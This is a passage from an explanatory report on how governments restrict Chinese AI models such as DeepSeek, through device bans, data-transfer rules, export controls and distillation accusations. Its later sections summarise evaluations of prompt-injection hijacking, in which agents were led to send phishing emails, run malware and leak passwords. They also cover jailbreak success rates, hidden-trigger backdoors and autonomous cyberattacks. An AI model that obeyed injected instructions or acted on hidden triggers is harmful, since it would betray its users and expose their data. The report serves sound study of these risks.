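| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Governor barred it from state devices and networks |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Cybersecurity agency issued a warning, and the government banned it in state administration |

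NASA and the US Navy also told their staff early on not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

Governments often cited concerns about data as the reason for their bans. Taiwan's ministry warned of information leaking across the border, and South Korea's ministries worried about how much data DeepSeek collected. Australia's Home Affairs department said DeepSeek posed an unacceptable security risk to the government, but its direction did not apply to the public.

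The Czech measure goes further than a block on devices. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) issued its warning under the country's cybersecurity law, which also covers organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations don't have to stop using DeepSeek, but they must include the threat in their risk assessments and respond to it. A hospital or electricity company could in theory keep using the service, but it would have to justify the decision.

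NÚKIB's three main reasons were that DeepSeek protected data poorly in transit and in handling, collected kinds of data that could identify users, and was subject to Chinese law and politics. The first two could appear in a privacy regulator's order, and the third is close to what Berlin's regulator had said twelve days earlier. The two authorities thus reached much the same view of DeepSeek under different laws, but NÚKIB could attach duties to its finding immediately, while Berlin's regulator was still waiting for Apple and Google to reply.

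### Two American powers over the whole market

None of these measures stops a private person from using DeepSeek. The United States has two legal tools that could, but it doesn't appear to have used either against a general AI model.

**Commerce Department reviews.** A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on information technology deals that involve companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". The list of adversaries includes China and Russia. The department's 2021 review procedure named AI among the technologies it could review. The department can act against one company, as in June 2024, when it banned the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. It can also write a rule for a whole class of products. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced such a rule for internet-connected cars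 with Chinese or Russian technology in *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025).

The software part of that rule took effect on 17 March 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), cars sold in the United States may no longer use connectivity or automated driving software from Chinese or Russian companies, unless the manufacturer has an authorisation. Automated driving software normally includes AI, so this is the closest Commerce has come to banning a foreign model.

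Commerce has considered going further. In the summer of 2025 it circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked this and several other proposals, including an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. The shelved measures came under discussion again in July 2026, after the release of a strong new version of Kimi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. No rule appears to have followed.

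Senior leaders of the office that runs the reviews were reportedly pushed out or reassigned. Dingell (2026), a House Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary in February 2026 to ask why, and whether any work on Chinese technology had stopped as a result.

A broad ban would also meet legal and political objections. Commerce's power comes from an emergency economic law that exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020, judges relied on those exemptions to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are informational materials too. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, objects on commercial grounds, saying the leading American labs want the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

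Congress responded to the failed TikTok ban in 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing an app controlled by a company from a foreign adversary unless the owner sells it. An app store that violates it risks a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user, far more than Apple or Google risked by refusing Berlin's notice. The act names TikTok and ByteDance and lets the president add other companies after a public notice and a report to Congress.

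A chatbot fits the definition poorly. For a company the law doesn't name to qualify, its service must have more than a million monthly users and let them create accounts, post content and see what others post. DeepSeek replies to each user privately, so users don't see each other's questions. A chatbot that let people publish their conversations for others to read might qualify, but a president who relied on that interpretation would probably be sued.

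The TikTok law is the most drastic security law that the United States has passed against a foreign app, and it still matters for AI because the Supreme Court upheld it on personal data grounds. In January 2025 the Court rejected a free speech challenge to the law, relying on the government's interest in keeping the personal data of about 170 million American users from China. It did not rely on the classified evidence that the government had filed.

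Trump postponed enforcement of the US TikTok law several times, and in January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

### How a security order compares with a privacy order

DHS acted on the possibility that Chinese officials could read federal employees' prompts, and did not report that they ever had. Ireland's DPC also acted on a possibility in the TikTok case, but it had to set out its reasoning in a long public decision. DHS described Chinese law in a broad sentence or two, and anything else the council gave it remains secret. The secret material may make a much stronger case than the public text, but outsiders cannot check.

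Declared security measures are not always faster than data protection enforcement. Texas and Taiwan acted within a day of the Garante's order, because a government can block an app on its own computers with little more than an instruction. The DHS order came eighteen months after the release of R1, though that was still quicker than the DPC's decision on TikTok.

The Italian order covers everyone in Italy, while the DHS order covers only part of one government and its suppliers. The DHS order may still keep DeepSeek out of more places, because Mullin was instructing agencies that have to follow his orders and contractors who could lose their contracts, whereas the Garante was instructing a company in Hangzhou that denied having to obey it.

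DeepSeek can challenge the American order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of receiving notice of it. If that period began with publication, it ends on 19 December 2026. The court can throw out an order that is arbitrary or lacks enough support in the record, but the government may show the judges classified evidence that DeepSeek does not see. American judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. In Ireland, by contrast, TikTok got the DPC's orders cancelled because of gaps in the regulator's reasoning.

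The biggest difference for the company is whether it can fix the problem. DeepSeek returned to the South Korean app stores after correcting specific faults. Under the 2018 American act, the council is supposed to tell a supplier, where practicable, what steps might lead it to withdraw its recommendation, and the secretary must review each order at least once a year. The Italian order has no review date. But a review helps only if the company can change what DHS objects to, and DHS's main complaint is that DeepSeek is a Chinese company subject to Chinese law. Moving all its servers to Dublin might not be enough, because DHS also distrusts the models.

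Diplomacy can also avert a ban, or at least delay it. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A president may lawfully weigh a security measure against a trade deal, but European privacy regulators may not, because the GDPR requires them to act independently of their governments.

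## How do controls on outgoing data and technology compare?

Under the DHS order, federal agencies may not bring in DeepSeek. Two other sets of American rules cover outgoing data and technology. The Justice Department limits deals that would give China and five other countries large amounts of data on Americans, and the Commerce Department limits exports of chips, software and technology. Both are declared security measures that affect Chinese AI companies, but they affect a foreign chatbot's access to customers very differently.

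### The Justice Department's data rule

In February 2024 President Biden signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to stop hostile states from acquiring bulk sensitive data on Americans. The resulting rule, Part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 8 April 2025. Full enforcement began on 9 July, according to *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"*, a guide by the law firm Constangy.

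The US bulk data rule is the nearest American equivalent of the GDPR's transfer restrictions, but it names the countries it targets. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide from the University of Colorado's medical campus, lists China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba as the "countries of concern". A company based in one of them is a "covered person", and so is any company at least 50% owned by such companies. DeepSeek is covered automatically because it is based in China, so nobody first has to study Chinese surveillance law, as TikTok had to do for the Irish regulator.

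The rule applies to six kinds of personal data, and usually only in bulk. The thresholds are in section 202.205:

| Kind of data | Bulk means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human "omic" data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
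| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a Social Security number tied to a phone's advertising ID | 100,000 people |

Companies have to add up all the data they have given the same recipient over the previous twelve months. A dataset containing several kinds of data is generally subject to the lowest threshold that applies to any of them. Some data linked to the US government, such as the movements of phones around listed military sites, have no threshold.

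Encrypted and anonymised records count towards the total. The GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to truly anonymous data, because they no longer concern an identifiable person. An intelligence agency may still learn a good deal from ten thousand anonymised medical histories, especially if it can match them with other datasets.

### Prohibited and restricted deals

The Justice Department prohibits some deals outright and allows others on conditions.

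The main prohibited deal is data brokerage, which means selling data or licensing access to it when the receiving company did not collect it from the people concerned. An American hospital chain may not sell 12,000 patient histories to a Chinese AI lab for training. Any deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genomic or other "omic" data is also illegal.

The rule restricts supplier, employment and investment contracts with covered persons. A company may sign one only if it meets security requirements set by CISA, which also handles exceptions to the DHS order. Jackson Lewis, another law firm, stresses that the rule covers vendors and contractors, so a company can fall under it without selling data. Since October 2025, companies with restricted contracts have also needed a compliance programme and yearly audits.

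The rule covers AI to some extent. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to it worldwide, including to its parent. If the subsidiary knows, or should know, that customers could get the chatbot to repeat the data, selling access can break the rule even if the subsidiary never transfers the records themselves.

### A clinic with 12,000 patients

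Suppose a clinic in Ohio pays a Chinese company to summarise its patients' notes, using a model on servers in China. It sends the notes of 1,000 new patients each month. After ten months it has sent data on 10,000 people, but the data counts as bulk only above that number. The first new patient in the eleventh month takes it over the threshold, and by the end of the year the total is 12,000.

The contract is then restricted, because the Chinese company is a supplier. Under CISA's requirements, the clinic must prevent the supplier from seeing data that it could link to identifiable people. Encryption alone won't do this because the model has to read the notes, which is the reason the EDPB gave in Europe. The clinic could remove everything that identifies a patient, but that is hard to do reliably in free text, where a doctor may have mentioned the patient's job, village or rare disease. For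 most clinics the restriction would probably amount to a ban.

A clinic in Turin that does the same thing makes a transfer as soon as it sends one patient's notes, so it has to show essential equivalence from the start.

| What the clinic gives the Chinese company in a year | Ohio, Justice Department rule | Turin, GDPR transfer rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient's notes | Not covered | Covered |
| 9,000 patients' notes | Not covered | Covered |
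| 12,000 patients' notes | Restricted | Covered |
| 150 patients' genome sequences | Prohibited | Covered |
| 12,000 patients' notes, sold for training | Prohibited | Covered |

The Ohio clinic has other duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which applies from the first patient. HIPAA requires a contract with the supplier but does not restrict the countries where records may go.

Volume matters a little under the GDPR too, because a patient's explicit consent might cover a single transfer but hardly a constant stream. Consent makes no difference in Ohio, because the Justice Department declined to exempt data that people had agreed to share. That makes sense for a security rule, since the Chinese state learns just as much from data that people share willingly.

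The two laws also differ for suppliers in other countries. If the model runs in India, which has no adequacy decision, the Turin clinic must put safeguards in place and assess Indian law. The Ohio clinic can generally sign the supply contract without restriction, as long as the Indian company is not a covered person. If the Ohio clinic sells the data to an Indian buyer, the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern.

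Neither set of rules covers users who give their own data directly to a foreign company. When a woman in Ohio types her symptoms into DeepSeek's website, no data brokerage takes place, and one person's symptoms are not bulk data. Under the EDPB's reading of "transfer", the EU transfer rules do not cover a user in Turin who does the same, although the rest of the GDPR still protects that user. The United States has no comparable general privacy law.

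### The 2024 law on data brokers

Congress had dealt with part of this problem in April 2024, when it passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in the same foreign aid package as the TikTok law, as Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) describes. Since June 2024, the act has barred data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies that those countries control.

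The act has no volume threshold, so one person's record is enough to trigger it, as in Europe. Its list of sensitive data is also broader than the one in the Justice Department's rule, and includes private messages and login details. A company counts as controlled if an owner based in one of the four countries holds 20% of it, compared with half under the Justice Department's rule.

But the act applies only to brokers, meaning companies that trade in data they did not collect directly from the people it describes. The Ohio clinic is not a broker, because it collected its records from its own patients and is buying a service. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the act, while the Justice Department can seek prison sentences of up to twenty years for wilful breaches of its own rule.

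### Chips and model weights

Export controls apply to a different part of the AI business. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also wrote the connected-car rule, has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies legally avoided part of this requirement by renting the same chips in data centres outside China. American export law generally treats renting out computing power as a service, not an export, so the rentals did not need a licence.

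BIS closed much of that gap in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS still does not license the renting itself, but requires a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

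"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (quoted in CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Most buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

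BIS also briefly tried to control exports of AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few if any models had passed that threshold at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the category, so American law currently has no specific export control on model weights.

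Even the January 2025 rule did not cover open weights. American export law does not apply to technology or software published without restrictions on sharing it, and posting it on a public website counts as publishing. If OpenAI keeps a model's weights on its own servers, the government could in principle require a licence to send them to Beijing. The government cannot require one after OpenAI posts the weights for anyone to download, as it did with its gpt-oss models in 2025.

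### What listing DeepSeek would do

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A committee from several departments decides who goes on it. In November 2026 it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including the data centre operator Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The rule cites a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips but does not state that any of them had done so. Each company needs a licence for every item covered by American export law, and Commerce will review applications with a presumption of denial.

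DeepSeek is not on the list, although the interagency panel had approved adding it. According to Stan, the panel also approved adding more than a hundred other Chinese companies, including the memory chipmaker CXMT. Later evidence fits the report. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October Commerce had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, and DeepSeek was not among November's additions. The reported motive, avoiding friction with Beijing, is harder to check because Commerce publishes the companies it adds but not the proposals it shelves.

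If Commerce listed DeepSeek, American companies could not sell it chips, software or unpublished technical know-how without a licence. Americans could still download its models, use its app and pay for its API, because none of these sends the company a controlled item.

Even ordinary source code and engineering data are items under export law if they are unpublished. On a plain reading, a programmer who pasted an employer's private code into a listed company's chatbot would be exporting it without a licence. A listing could therefore limit some business use of the hosted service, but only because of what users put in their prompts.

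Putting a company on the Entity List does little to keep its models out, as the case of Zhipu, now Z.AI, shows. Commerce listed the company in January 2025, and it released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026.

### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is common and often legitimate, as when a company uses its own large model to train a smaller one, but American AI companies object when competitors distill their models in breach of the terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of this in early 2026, and that April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about it, as described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the U.S. response "governmental fist-shaking" and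 doubted that it would worry the Chinese labs.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI wrote that six companies had taken billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring this data.

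The general accusation is plausible, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but some of the detail is careless. They wrote that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 using a list of American models that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model came out at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1, so at most it could have helped with later versions of V3. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which is odd in a list of things taken without permission because OpenAI gives away its weights under a permissive licence.

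China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the same month and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report the ministry's spokesperson as saying that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation. The technique is widely used, but that does not answer the complaint about breaking the terms of use.

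In a non-binding advisory, the agencies advised American labs to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The firmest action so far has come from the companies. Zhou describes new safeguards at Anthropic, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction". No sanction for distillation appears to have followed yet.

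The companies' defences may be working anyway. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because distilling had become harder. It also reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. These claims come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and a lab that is behind schedule has some reason to blame the US government. Still, they are the most direct evidence that American measures are slowing Chinese model development.

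### Why a data rule can keep a model out

Export licensing applies when something leaves the country. A Chinese model that reaches an American or European customer is an import, and American export law doesn't require a licence for that. The Commerce Department can delay the next Kimi model or make it more expensive by withholding the chips used to train it. It might also slow the hosted service abroad, if the company rents American chips in Malaysia to serve foreign users. Once the model exists, export controls give customers almost no reason to avoid it.

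A hosted chatbot, however, can't work without its customers' data. A clinic that uses a model on a Chinese server to summarize its notes must send those notes to China. A rule that blocks the transfer therefore blocks the service too, so a law written to control data exports also restricts imports of AI services.

DOJ's rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, is also easier to enforce because it puts the duty on "United States persons". The Justice Department can pursue a clinic in Ohio without pursuing DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Italy's Garante and the Berlin regulator tried to discipline DeepSeek itself, which had little to lose. European regulators could use the US approach under Chapter V of the GDPR, because they can reach and fine a European business that sends its customers' data to DeepSeek's API.

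The Justice Department's rule is in one way broader than the DHS order, which names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The rule also applies to Kimi, Z.AI's models and any Chinese service that launches next year, without a new decision for each. In practice it will mostly deter hospitals, banks, insurers and other businesses with a lot of sensitive records. It doesn't cover a software company that sends only its own code to a Chinese API, since that involves no personal data. It also doesn't cover a small clinic with 9,000 patients.

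## Do any of these rules reach a model that anyone can download?

The Justice Department's rule and the GDPR's transfer rules both depend on someone sending data to China. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a user can run one without sending the company anything. Suppose a hospital in Leipzig wants to use V4 Pro, a large DeepSeek model from 2026, to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. Whether European law allows this depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

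### One hospital and four ways of using the model

The quickest way for a hospital to use DeepSeek on patient notes is for a doctor to paste them into the company's app. The hospital is the controller for sending the notes, and DeepSeek, under its own privacy policy, is the controller for what it does with them afterwards. The notes go to China, and sending them counts as a transfer because the hospital, unlike a patient typing in her own symptoms, is a controller. The hospital would need standard contractual clauses with DeepSeek and the kind of assessment of Chinese law that TikTok failed to provide.

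If the hospital's software calls DeepSeek's API instead, the hospital is the controller and DeepSeek acts as its processor. The notes still reach China, so the transfer rules still apply. German social law is stricter than those rules. Section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code, in force since 2024, lets hospitals process health data in a cloud service only in the EEA or in a country with an adequacy decision. China has none, so even a very good assessment of Chinese law wouldn't help. A hospital could also send notes to DeepSeek unknowingly, by buying a letter-writing tool from a company that uses DeepSeek's API.

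The hospital could instead rent V4 Pro from a cloud company that has downloaded the weights. The cloud company would then be the hospital's processor, and DeepSeek would receive no data. If the cloud company were European, the notes would stay in the EEA. If it were American, US authorities might be able to demand the notes from the parent company even if the servers were in Frankfurt. The hospital doesn't currently have to assess US surveillance law if the company has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, but it would have to if the Court of Justice struck down the framework in Latombe's appeal.

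Finally, the hospital could run the weights on its own servers, so that no outside company receives the notes. This option raises the fewest legal problems but is probably the most expensive. US government testers ran V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so many hospitals would have to rent chips or use a smaller model.

The table adds two American users: a contractor that processes benefit claims for a civilian federal agency and a private firm with no government work.

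| Way of using V4 Pro | Controller of the hospital's data | Do prompts reach China? | Rule for the German hospital | Rule for the US federal contractor | Rule for the private US firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Hospital, then DeepSeek for its own uses | Yes | GDPR transfer rules | DHS order | Justice Department rule, for bulk sensitive data |
| DeepSeek's API | Hospital | Yes | GDPR transfer rules, section 393 | DHS order | Justice Department rule, for bulk sensitive data |
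| Weights on a European cloud | Hospital | No | General GDPR duties | DHS order, on most readings | None specific to China |
| Weights on an American cloud | Hospital | No | General GDPR duties, EU–US framework | DHS order, on most readings | None specific to China |
| Weights on the user's own servers | Hospital | No | General GDPR duties | DHS order, on most readings | None specific to China |

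The "general GDPR duties" include keeping patients' data secure and having a legal basis for using it. They apply equally to a French or an American model. One of these duties may also require the hospital to find out how DeepSeek trained the model.

### Can the weights themselves be personal data?

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, which can include people's names, addresses and medical histories. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a model's weights are still not personal data, because they hold statistical links between fragments of words and no records about anyone. That December, the EDPB told regulators in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) to decide the question case by case instead.

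A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data from it directly, and also very unlikely that it would reveal such data in reply to questions, whether or not the questioner was looking for it. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* connects this to the older European test for anonymous data, which includes whether anyone could single a person out or link records about them.

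An open-weight model will probably have more trouble passing. If someone sends ChatGPT thousands of prompts designed to extract training data, OpenAI can notice and close the account. DeepSeek can't do either to someone running their own copy of V4 Pro.

If the weights do contain personal data, the Leipzig hospital processes those data by running the model, so it has to ask whether DeepSeek obtained them lawfully. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* stresses that this duty applies even when an outside supplier built the model. The hospital has to check where the data came from and whether anyone has found the training unlawful, and it must look harder where its own use is riskier. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use that involves no personal data, according to A&O Shearman's summary of the EDPB opinion, *EDPB publishes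 opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

The hospital would have little evidence of whether a DeepSeek model was trained lawfully. The Garante never got a satisfactory answer about the company's training data, and its order did not establish that the training was unlawful. A hospital that chose OpenAI's open-weight model would face a similar question, because a court annulled the Garante's finding against OpenAI's training without deciding whether the finding was right. The opinion therefore does little to screen out Chinese models in particular.

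No regulator appears to have acted against a deployer for using an unlawfully trained model. Erasure, one of the remedies the opinion leaves open to regulators, is much weaker against open weights. South Korea could order Alipay to erase its scoring model because Alipay had the model. If a regulator made DeepSeek delete V4 Pro, the copies other people had already downloaded would still work.

### What did DHS mean by "DeepSeek implementations"?

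Of the rules in the table, only the DHS order might apply to the weights wherever they run. That depends on the meaning of "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the notice. The notice doesn't define "implementations".

On a narrow reading, the word means the services DeepSeek itself runs, its app and API. This fits the main concern behind the order, that federal employees' prompts could end up in China. The phrase would then not cover a copy of V4 Pro that an American cloud runs in Virginia. The cloud's customers could still have a problem, because a model that DeepSeek made is naturally a DeepSeek product, whoever installs it.

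A middle reading fits the order better. Software developers normally call a working version of a design an implementation, and a running copy of the model is one. The phrase would then cover the copy in Virginia and any product built on it. It would also cover a fine-tuned version (one that a company has trained further on, say, its own tax forms), since most of the numbers in it are still DeepSeek's. DHS's warning about malware in the models themselves would be pointless if a copy became acceptable once an American company hosted it.

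On the widest reading, the order covers anything that a DeepSeek model helped to make. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, consider it unclear whether the order covers models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and give Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example. Such models contain none of DeepSeek's weights. Nemotron is one of the main American open-weight families, so on this reading DHS would be removing an American alternative to Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee recommended building such alternatives. The order's wording allows this reading, though DHS may well not have intended it.

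Contractors also have to guess what counts as using a banned product. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explained that after the Acronis order, contractors with new contracts could not supply Acronis products to the agencies the order covered. Supplying a product is fairly easy to recognise, but the standard contract clause also prohibits "use", a term the National Law Review noted nobody has defined. An employee on a federal project who asks a local copy of V4 Pro to tidy up meeting notes may or may not be breaking the rule. The House committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, which means many contractors could not say which of their suppliers' tools contain one.

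### Faults that come with the weights

Keeping the notes in Leipzig deals with the risk of Chinese officials reading them, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. The main public tests of its behavior come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The most worrying result for a hospital was about agents, which are models that can act, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. If the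 Leipzig hospital let an agent open referral letters, an attacker could use a forged letter to make it forward patient records to a stranger, without anyone in China being involved.

R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's political leadership clearly preferred one result. The gap is still too large for a modest bias in the test design to explain.

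The office's latest evaluation of a DeepSeek model, published in May (CAISI, 2026), covers V4 Pro's abilities and cost, but not its security. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated its overall ability with a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and close to OpenAI's GPT-5.

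| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
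| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The gap is small on well-known public tests and large on the two that developers could not easily have trained on. DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6, based on other benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had found a comparable American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best, so the cost argument against DeepSeek has weakened.

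For security, the best recent evidence is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which included DeepSeek V4 as a comparison. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as a hospital would. It gave each model fake emails, calendar events and documents, tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and picked the one that worked best on each model. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system then searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

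GLM-5.2 is also Chinese, so not all Chinese models are weak at resisting hijacking. The comparison with American models is also a little unfair, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on and the Chinese models without any. A self-hosted model comes without those filters, but a careful hospital could add its own.

### Censorship, bad code and hidden behaviour

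DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government positions even when they run outside China, because the tendency is in the weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading official narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. In December 2025, on a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI did not test German. This tendency is unlikely to affect a discharge letter, but a school or a newsroom should care about it.

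Political training may also have side effects on unrelated work. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, describes a study in which the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek models to write software. The models normally did this well, but their code had more security flaws when the request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as repressed minorities. FDD takes this as a sign that the models act on the party line. It is at least as plausible that training the models to avoid certain subjects damaged their other behaviour whenever those subjects came up.

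Deliberately hidden behaviour would be worse and harder to find. A developer could train a model to act normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase would probably never see the hidden behaviour. The House committee warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Testing does have that limit, but the warning is not evidence that anyone has planted such a trigger in a DeepSeek model, and no public case appears to exist.

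Other dangers fall on people who never use the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, which sells rival models, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build working cyberattacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated company network in one of ten attempts. An attacker can download such a model and use it to attack the Leipzig hospital, whichever models German privacy law allows the hospital itself to run.

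Public testing has not kept up with new releases. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, though the office did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. NIST, its parent institute, lists no evaluation of a DeepSeek model after V4 Pro, and DeepSeek has released newer versions since. DeepSeek paid for the most recent outside test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. Those are decent terms, but DeepSeek still has some influence because it can choose whether to commission the next test.

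### What a rule about data misses and what it blocks

The transfer rules stop the hospital's notes from reaching a country where officials could demand them, which matters a good deal for medical records, but they don't address the faults in the weights. Article 32, the GDPR's general security duty, covers some of these faults, because a hospital that gave a hijackable agent access to patient records would be failing to protect them. But the hospital has to find the weakness itself, and Article 32 does not cover censorship.

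The transfer rules would also hardly apply if the hospital's programmers used DeepSeek's API to write part of the patient record system, because the programmers would send only code. But any security hole in the code the model wrote would end up in the system that holds every patient's records.

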